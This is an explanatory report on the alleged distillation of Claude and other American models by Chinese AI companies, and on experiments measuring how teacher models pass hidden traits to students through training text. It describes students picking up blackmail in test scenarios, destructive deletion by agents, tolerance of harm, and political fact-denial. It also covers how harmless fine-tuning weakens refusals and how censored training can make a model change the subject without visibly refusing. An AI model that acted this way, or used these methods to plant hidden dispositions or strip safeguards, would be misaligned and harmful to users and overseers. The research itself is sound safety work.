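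A faint but consistent preference can therefore affect training as much as a strong one when nothing else separates the answers. When the answers also differ in quality, the standard deviation of the scores is larger and the faint preference has less effect. If DeepSeek used Claude's scores in this way, searching the training data for Claude's stock phrases would turn up nothing, even if Claude's preferences had shaped the model.

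The rubrics, which Anthropic has not published, would affect how much of Claude's judgment passes into DeepSeek's model. A criterion such as "the final number is correct" leaves the grader almost no discretion, but "the tone is appropriate" requires Claude to decide what counts as appropriate, and that decision becomes part of the reward. If DeepSeek wrote the criteria, the scores would reflect both its priorities and Claude's interpretation of the criteria.

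Anthropic could observe the grading requests and Claude's replies. It states without a qualifier that the scores were used to train a model by reinforcement learning, but this is its interpretation. Developers also use such scores to evaluate a finished model or to decide which examples to keep in a dataset.

### Claude as a writer of censorship-safe text

DeepSeek also had Claude produce what Anthropic calls "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic gives no example. Its wording suggests that Claude rewrote the queries, but the term could also cover safe replies to them.

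Rewritten questions could help a developer build a censored chatbot in several ways. For example, the developer could have Claude turn a question about a jailed dissident into a harmless one about how Chinese courts are organized, then have a model answer the harmless question. Training the student model on the original question paired with that answer would teach it to talk about courts when a user asks about the dissident. The student would change the subject without visibly refusing, so a test that only counted refusals would miss the censorship.

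Anthropic writes that DeepSeek "likely" wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, the only statement in its account of DeepSeek that it marks as a guess. The same requests would also fit other purposes, such as removing forbidden subjects from a set of prompts while keeping its size and variety, or producing pairs of sensitive and harmless questions for a filter that runs separately from the chatbot. Anthropic does not report finding the rewrites in the training data of any released model.

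The grading and the rewriting matter more to alignment transfer than the millions of coding exchanges because they concern how a model should behave rather than mostly what it can do. As a grader, Claude may pass on its own preferences. But when it rewrites political questions on instruction, it helps produce behavior that it does not show itself, since by default it will discuss dissidents and authoritarianism. A model that copied Claude's ordinary answers would be less censored. DeepSeek had to decide which subjects to avoid and ask Claude for suitable text.

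Anthropic does not say how DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges divide among reasoning, grading and rewriting. The total is small compared with MiniMax's 13 million, but that does not show that the effect on conduct was small, because a developer can shape conduct with little data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If only a tenth of DeepSeek's exchanges were political rewrites, there would be 15,000 of them, more than all the answers OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT.

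### From the White House memo to the joint advisory

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Defense One reported that the memo named no company. Axios noted in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* that the memo came a month before President Trump was due in Beijing. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

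Kratsios wrote that these distillation campaigns could strip away the mechanisms that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar claim about safeguards, which experiments on distilled models can test. All three were warning about what distilled models lose, which may be one reason their accounts contain so little about the behavior those models acquire.

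In June Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. Anthropic suggested that the United States "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese AI labs and noted that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and is subject to American regulation, Lawfare reported. The same month Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model.

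The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (AA26-251A; NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

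Most of the abilities the agencies list are again technical, such as mathematics, software engineering and step-by-step reasoning. Some relate more to how an assistant behaves. The agencies list "coach/assistant capabilities", answering questions, and creative and occupational writing for DeepSeek, and customer service dialogue and character creation for Alibaba. A model that learns customer service from Claude or GPT-5 learns how to apologize, how much to promise and when to say no. The agencies describe each entry in only a few words and publish no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much of this material the companies collected.

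The NSA, CISA and FBI also report that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, identify as a MiniMax product. If this worked and MiniMax trained on the results, the training text would contain MiniMax's name where Claude's might have been. A model can therefore learn from Claude without picking up its name, so one that correctly names its maker may still have learned from a competitor.

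Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. The list can't be used as evidence that DeepSeek built the original R1 on those eight models. It also doesn't contradict what DeepSeek told the referees about o1, because o1 is not on it.

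The list of 18 models for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on, and it appears to count one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname. These slips suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely, though they don't make the central accusation false. The lists are not a reliable guide to whether a particular version of R1 picked up habits from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

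### Seven companies and 190 million exchanges

Anthropic published a longer account the same month. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) it describes distillation by seven Chinese companies since February and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
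| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek is third by total but second by daily average. On an average day in that fortnight, it sent more than five times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in its entire February report.

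Not all of the exchanges are training examples. In most of its exchanges, Zhipu asked Claude to clean up reasoning text that it had already collected from Claude. Alibaba's campaign sought Claude's written reasoning on programming and other long tasks, and Anthropic says this material helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic made no claim this definite about released models in February.

Anthropic can sometimes learn more than query logs would show because Chinese developers also use Claude to write code. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba had Claude help build its systems for developing models. A company that asks Claude to debug a training program shows Anthropic part of the program. This could explain why Anthropic states without qualification that Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning but writes that Zhipu "likely"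 used Claude's outputs throughout its training, although Anthropic does not give this as the reason.

Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu and Xiaomi had also used Claude as a judge. Zhipu had it judge model outputs and score and filter training data, and Xiaomi had it judge the quality of certain answers. With DeepSeek's earlier rubrics, that makes three Chinese developers whose models may have learned partly from Claude's preferences. Anthropic doesn't say what standards any of them asked Claude to apply. It mentions no further political rewriting in its September account of DeepSeek.

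The report also describes new sources of prompts. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using programming tools. Xiaomi sent Claude conversations that users had already had with its own models, and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

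Like the ShareGPT conversations, these exchanges contain real users' requests, which may include some that the teacher refuses. Anthropic gives the example of a Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, who wanted surveillance footage analyzed to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. If Moonshot kept the exchange, Claude's response could have become a training example, whether Claude refused or complied. Anthropic does not report which it did. Such requests may have been a small share of the relayed traffic, since much of it came from programmers.

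These relays also complicate tests of finished models. Someone who queried Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's own service during that period may have been talking to Claude, so a reply that sounded like Claude or called itself Claude was not evidence of what the Chinese model had learned. Researchers avoid this problem by downloading the model's weights and running it themselves.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. If that is right, the summer's counts may be close to a peak for Claude. The new methods do not affect text that Chinese developers have already collected.

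### What the terms of service forbid

Toner told the Senate that a developer breaks a contract by training a competing model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The company whose terms are broken usually closes the account, and it could also sue. It is less clear whether distillation is theft. Toner said it might count as improperly acquiring trade secrets if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Anthropic says false identities and stolen payment cards helped Chinese developers gain access, and using these would be wrong even if the terms allowed distillation. A contract binds only those who accept it, so a student who downloads an old dataset of ChatGPT conversations may never have agreed to one. Academic researchers distill American models openly, and Toner said people largely accept this as long as the result does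 not compete commercially. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed Anthropic's February accusations within a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

A response written by Claude, such as a refusal, has the same effect in training a student model whether the developer obtained it through a false account, bought it or found it on a web page.

### China's replies and the charge of double standards

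The day after the joint advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press, according to its story *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), published by ABC News.

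The commerce ministry answered at more length the same day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The spokesperson also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. These defenses are in some tension, since the second would matter most if the companies had done what the Americans describe. In Xinhua's report, the ministry did not dispute any particular figure, account or model.

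The ministry accused the United States of double standards, citing some American companies' disclosures that they had distilled Chinese models. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers publish many of their models openly, and the spokesperson described them as open to American companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the use they complain about. A closer parallel is that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models partly on text whose authors say they never gave permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations who say the companies illegally trained on their work.

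Someone who thinks the American companies are hypocrites for complaining can still accept their counts, including the 151 million requests they say Alibaba sent to Claude.

### The accusers' interests

The Taipei Times described distillation as a possible business threat to OpenAI and Anthropic because they charge for their best models, while many Chinese models are free to download or much cheaper. A reputation for copying could make customers warier of Chinese products, and government action against distillation could make those products harder to improve.

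Anthropic's accusations also support its existing position in favor of export controls on advanced chips. Some opponents of the controls cite the quick progress of Chinese developers as proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic replied in February that this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that distilling at such a scale requires advanced chips. The US government has used the accusations as leverage too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distill American models, KEYT reported, and the September advisory came out a few weeks before planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping.

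The American companies probably did not invent the traffic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each reported distillation on their own services, and Anthropic's claims are specific enough for the companies it names to rebut. The reports are not fully independent of one another. Anthropic says it shares its findings with other AI companies and with the authorities, so the agencies' advisory may partly repeat what Anthropic told them. The accusers' interests are a stronger reason for caution about their claims regarding the traffic's purpose and importance, because those claims depend on how they interpret the logs.

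In April 2026, Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, and she thought they gain at least some benefit. But distillation supplies only part of a training process and cannot reproduce a whole model, and she considered it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Other factors, including innovation by Chinese scientists, seemed to her at least as important. She added that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays.

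The agencies contradict this by describing distillation as the "core" of Chinese strategy. They had five more months of evidence and access to secret information, while Toner was judging mainly from the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic had reported by then. But the agencies infer the importance of distillation from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. Scale shows that the companies wanted the data very much. Measuring how much the data helped would require comparing models trained with and without it, and neither side has published such a comparison for any of the accused companies' main models.

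Both assessments are also about ability. Distillation could have a large effect on how a Chinese model behaves even if it contributed little to the model's ability.

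## Experiments on the manner and dispositions a student picks up

American companies can count the requests Chinese developers send to their models, but they can't see what a student model learns from the answers. Researchers can measure this in experiments where they choose the teacher, keep all of its text and compare the student with a control model trained on other text. A teacher's manner passes to the student easily. Dispositions, such as a willingness to risk harming people to reach a goal, pass less reliably, and whether they pass depends heavily on whether the teacher and student started out as the same model.

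### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on benchmark tasks that the training data barely covered, the students were hardly better than their base models. They had copied ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without its accuracy, and the crowd workers often missed the errors. The students also wrote less toxic text than the base models, so they had picked up some of ChatGPT's restraint.

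In *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little fine-tuning data a model needs. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most of them written by people, and used no preference training. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

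Both conclusions now need qualifying. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained students on a teacher's correct, step-by-step answers to science questions. Nearly all the students then scored higher, even on subjects missing from the training data, so text that shows a teacher's reasoning can pass on ability as well as style. Later experiments confirm LIMA's conclusion that a small set of examples can change a model's behavior a great deal. But they also show that deleting those examples often fails to remove the behavior, because the rest of the teacher's text carries it too.

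### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered that a student can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait, and named this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request) such as "You love owls."
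2. They ask the teacher to continue number sequences. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same starting model, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

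In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student trained on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87% of the time. The researchers trained that student with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. When they trained all the parameters on the same sequences, the student named the cat 3% of the time.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from results like the second one, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect depends on LoRA. They also found that it depends on context. One of their Qwen students mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues have since disproved the claim about LoRA by showing that training all the parameters on 500,000 sequences also passed the preference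 on strongly. Training whole models on a lot of data therefore doesn't by itself protect a large developer from subliminal learning.

The effect has limits even when both models are the same. In Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard procedure worked clearly in only one of four models, and it failed to pass on the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans.

### Why a shared starting model matters

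Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences passed on a trait only when the teacher and student started from the same model. Training a Qwen model on data from a GPT teacher, for example, didn't transfer the hidden trait, as *Subliminal Learning Across Models* recounts.

Their mathematical explanation can be shown in a simplified case. Suppose that fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by moving its parameters from θ to θ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction and ε a small number. The student is still at θ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηεJᵀJΔ. To see whether this movement points toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

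Δᵀ(ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length is never negative, the step can't move the student away from the teacher along Δ, whatever the prompts are about. It moves the student closer if the trait affects the outputs at all. The argument fails for a student with a different starting model, because Δ is a list of changes to another network's parameters and has no counterpart in the student.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the condition through a model's internal activations. It treats a trait as a fixed direction added to these activations and finds that a student learns to reproduce that direction. Two versions of OLMo 3 built on the same base could use each other's directions, but models from different families could not.

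The condition is not absolute, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small base models on number sequences. They counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much it had risen in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
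|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

A few runs with separately initialized models did much better, and one rose by 61 points. But in Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

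Whether a skill transfers can also depend on the two models sharing an origin. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A second copy of Qwen3.6 got better at counting letters after training on these answers. A Nemotron model from NVIDIA did not, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. It could learn the skill, however, and reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

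OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek each pretrain their own base models, so GPT or Claude text should pass little to Qwen or DeepSeek through subliminal learning, which relies on patterns that only a copy of the same model can pick up. Subliminal learning may matter more inside a Chinese company. If the specialist models that taught DeepSeek-V4-Pro share a starting point with it, a trait that one specialist learned from American models' text could reach the final model through data that shows no sign of the trait.

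Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Users can't see these probabilities in closed models such as Claude, but they can in models that anyone can download. The American agencies' list for Moonshot includes one downloadable model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b.

### How much unsafe behavior passes to a copy

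König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how transfer grows as the teacher changes. They located the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then subtracted varying amounts of it to weaken the model's refusals. In each altered state the model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. A control copy learned from the unaltered model's answers. Finally, every teacher and student received 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage that led to an unsafe answer:

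| Strength of alteration | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues defined the transfer ratio as the student's increase over the control student, divided by the teacher's increase over its unaltered state. At the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. The Qwen student followed its teacher from mild alterations onward, while the Llama student hardly changed until its teacher complied with nearly everything. With 100 requests, a student's score could be off by about ten points. They always used the same model as teacher and student, so they did not test whether the behavior transfers between architectures, although they call the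 transfer robust across architectures.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested both kinds of teacher-student pair in the agent experiments of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama 8B teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was correct, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, and the researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They trained students on the remaining plans and tested them on ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules. Students that started as the same Llama model chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials on average, up from 1.2% before training, which is the 34.3-point rise for which the paper is best known. The rates varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%,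 8.8% and 37.8%.

Some of the rise came from fine-tuning itself, not from the teacher's habit. A control student whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks chose destruction first in 16.4% of episodes. Another, whose teacher was trained on the deletion tasks with each deletion replaced by a reversible action, did so in 6.9%. The plans were short and went straight to an action, so students apparently learned to act at once. When Dang and colleagues let the agents investigate before acting, the controls' rate fell to about 5%, while the student of the deleting teacher still chose destruction first in 24.9% of episodes.

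The deletion rate of a Qwen student of the same Llama teacher rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, though one of its three runs ended at 3.6%. Random harmless tasks alone had raised Llama's rate by 15 points, and there was no Qwen control, so the Qwen student's 9-point rise is weak evidence that the tendency to delete passed between model families. A smaller test with shell commands gave clearer evidence. The Llama teacher in that test had learned to use one particular permission command first. A Qwen student, which had never done this before training, did it 45% of the time afterward, even though the researchers had removed the command from its training data. They used only 20 tasks, which they consider enough to detect the effect but not to measure its size.

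### Ordinary answers between unrelated models

Chinese developers mostly collect explanations, code and conversation, not lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary Alpaca instructions. They removed answers that mentioned the country, and an AI judge removed those with even subtle signs of the preference. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Later researchers found faint traces of it in the remaining answers, which people and AI judges could often spot by reading.

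These traces explain why ordinary text can pass a disposition between different models, while number sequences mostly cannot. A hidden pattern in numbers depends on the parameters of one network, but frequent mentions of rain or fish and chips have the same associations for any model trained on English.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes an experiment in which the student was American and most of the teachers were Chinese, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Researchers trained the base model of Google's commercial Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, varying the source of the answers. These came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM 5.1, or a public dataset written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then measured three traits. Two of them, doubting that the year is 2026 and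 resorting to blackmail in an artificial test scenario, varied with the teacher. The third, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on which model answered them.

The team also tried to remove the first two traits, doubts about the date and blackmail, from the students of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The doubts came most strongly from 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates, and the blackmail from 540 role-play prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the public dataset's answers removed the trait. Deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect, because the remaining Gemini answers produced the same behavior. Adding Gemini's answers to only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate.

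*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the approach with downloadable models from different families and 20,000 prompts. Google's Gemma 4 blackmails almost every time in the test scenario. After training on its answers, an NVIDIA Nemotron model blackmailed in 26% of trials, up from 5%, but a Qwen base model stayed at 0 to 1%. Another Qwen student took on some of the distress that Gemma 3 shows under criticism, even though Conmy had filtered out every answer in which an AI judge detected negative emotion. The effect was mild, with an average score of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10.

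Conmy checked whether that student was distressed because it had come to believe it was Gemma. He deleted all answers that mentioned Google or its models and trained the student again. It no longer called itself Gemma but was just as distressed, so a student can pick up a teacher's disposition without calling itself by the teacher's name.

His third test concerns political honesty. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Conmy trained a small Llama base model on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, after a filter removed the four that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. The Llama model then denied about 35% of the facts, up from 1%. Conmy mentions follow-up work indicating that the cause may be broader political content in the remaining answers.

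He then added 660 questions about China to the training data. The rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when Gemma answered them honestly. The added questions made up about 3% of the data but had more influence than everything else Qwen had written. Conmy did not test the reverse, adding a few hundred censored answers to data from an honest Western teacher. If this works as well, a Chinese developer could train on a large amount of Claude's text and cancel the effect of its political candor with a small dataset.

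### Imprinting

Tang and Yen ran the most careful test of whether dispositions pass between model families through routine technical text. Their teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which they fine-tuned on 22 scenarios to make two versions, one more willing to accept harm to people and one more determined to avoid it. The two scored about the same on knowledge and reasoning. Both answered science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

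The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B from the French company Mistral, and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Tang and Yen tested them in scenarios where an AI managing an operation must choose between its goal and the safety of people. All three students moved toward their teacher's disposition. The table shows how often two of them avoided harm, first after normal training and then after training that skipped "divergence tokens", the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words:

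| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, divergence tokens skipped | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, divergence tokens skipped | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so the students reproduced most of the difference. Many divergence tokens were ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome", which no filter for harmful content would catch. Skipping a random 2% of positions did not narrow the gap.

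Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect either. The gap survived in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, though its size varied from 26.5 points when Granite rewrote the text for the Qwen student to 3.7 when Ministral rewrote it for another Ministral. The rewriter also influenced the student. Qwen students of the harm-avoiding teacher became 11 points more harm-avoiding than the untrained model when Granite had rewritten the text, and 10 points less harm-avoiding when Ministral had. These results suggest that a model used only to edit training text can still influence the student's dispositions. Some Chinese companies have used American models this way. Alibaba had GPT-4 reword existing answers, and Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning text.

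Tang and Yen then gave some students preference training on safety examples and compared students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the original Qwen3-32B. All of them became more careful. The gap between the two groups shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5.

A second teacher, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, gave weaker results. The two Mistral teachers produced somewhat different Qwen and Ministral students but had little effect on Granite. The disposition also stayed fairly narrow, since the students' compliance with openly harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's. The experiment shows clear transfer from a Chinese teacher to a French and an American student, and weaker transfer from a French teacher to a Chinese student. None of the teachers was a GPT or Claude model.

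In the last variation, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. Granite avoided harm in 42.5% of cases after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores and in 33.4% after training on the other teacher's. This resembles the grading that DeepSeek reportedly obtained from Claude, but Tang and Yen's teacher supplied token probabilities, which contain much more information per answer than a grade on a written rubric.

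### From small models to commercial training

Students have picked up at least four dispositions from teachers in unrelated model families by training on visible text: tolerance of harm to people, readiness to blackmail, a distressed tone, and denial of facts about China. But one Qwen student did not pick up the readiness to blackmail, and Granite picked up very little of Mistral's tolerance of harm. Preferences hidden in numbers and a skill hidden in unrelated answers mostly transferred only when teacher and student shared a starting model. The preference for deletion may also need a shared starting model, because its transfer to Qwen was too uneven to distinguish from the general effects of fine-tuning.

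Applying these findings to a Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers requires extrapolation. Most students had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Researchers had also deliberately exaggerated the dispositions of some teachers. Claude's ordinary dispositions may differ less than these exaggerated ones from what a Chinese model would have developed anyway. The Llama 2 students in König and colleagues' experiment barely responded to moderate changes in their teacher. But Google DeepMind and Conmy found that traits the teachers had acquired in normal development also transferred, and DeepMind's student was a commercial model.

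Commercial developers also mix text from many sources. When Google DeepMind varied the share of Gemini's answers at random, the student's doubts about the date grew steadily with that share, while blackmail appeared at a lower share. If a company takes a tenth of its fine-tuning data from Claude, its model might therefore pick up some of Claude's dispositions only faintly and others almost in full, and the company could not easily predict which.

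The effect of later training is the largest unknown. Tang and Yen applied one round of preference training, whereas a commercial developer may run reinforcement learning for weeks with goals of its own. None of these experiments followed a student through training on that scale. They make it likely that large amounts of Claude or GPT text had some effect on the dispositions of Chinese models at the fine-tuning stage, but only testing a released model can show whether that effect remains.

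## Whether safety refusals survive distillation

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against dangerous requests, but it did not report testing any such model. Other researchers' experiments found that refusals sometimes carry over and sometimes don't, depending mainly on whether the training data contains them.

The word "safeguards" covers both refusals and filters. A model can refuse a request in its own answer, and a student model can learn to do this from text. Filters are separate programs that American companies run to check requests and answers and block some of them. Training on Claude's answers can't copy a filter, so a developer that wants one has to build it. Anthropic is therefore right about filters, but its claim about refusals needs testing.

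### How harmless training can weaken refusals

A base model trained mostly on answers about coding and reasoning, like those Anthropic's February report describes, gets hardly any examples of refusals. An instruct model that already refuses dangerous requests may refuse them less often after the same training, because the training changes parameters that the model also uses when it refuses.

A simplified formula illustrates this. Suppose a student refuses a request with probability σ(*h* − *c*), where σ is the function in the reward model's loss, *h* is how harmful the request appears to the model, and *c* is the model's general readiness to answer. Take a dangerous request with *h* = 3 and a harmless one with *h* = −3. If *c* starts at 0, the student refuses the dangerous request 95% of the time and answers the harmless one 95% of the time. When it trains on an answer to the harmless request,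 the part of the loss that concerns the decision to answer is

loss = − log σ(3 + *c*)

This loss always falls as *c* rises, so training raises *c*. The student refuses the dangerous request 73% of the time at *c* = 2, but only 27% at *c* = 4. Each step is small because the student already answers most harmless requests, but nothing in the harmless data pushes *c* back down. Including refusals of dangerous requests in the training data would push it down, because their loss, −log σ(3 − *c*), grows with *c*.

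Tang and Yen's science answers passed on a general attitude to harm, but they didn't consistently pass on a tendency to refuse openly harmful requests, so a developer can't rely on harmless text to make a model refuse them.

### Students trained on harmless answers

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, an open-weight medical model. They trained LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers for about $12. They then gave each model 50 harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a medical license, and had an automatic classifier judge the answers. The trained LLaMA gave 43 unsafe answers, Meditron gave 33, and the original LLaMA gave 23. On 5,000 further requests that another model wrote, the rates of unsafe answers were 65%, 49% and 48%, in the same order.

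Jahan and Sun conclude that distillation transfers skill but not safety. Their experiment is a poor test of whether safety transfers, because the teacher, Meditron, answered two-thirds of harmful requests unsafely and so had little safety to pass on. Their two measures of Meditron's safety also conflict. By one count, it gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 requests, but the classifier marked 33 of its answers as unsafe, so at least 26 were counted as both abstaining and unsafe.

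The student may not even have come to resemble its teacher. On ordinary medical questions, its answers were less similar to Meditron's than the untrained LLaMA's were by one measure (0.42 against 0.50) and slightly more similar by another (0.35 against 0.32). The experiment shows that a model can become much less safe after training on harmless medical answers. But it had no control student trained on answers from another source, so it can't show whether Meditron contributed to the loss of safety.

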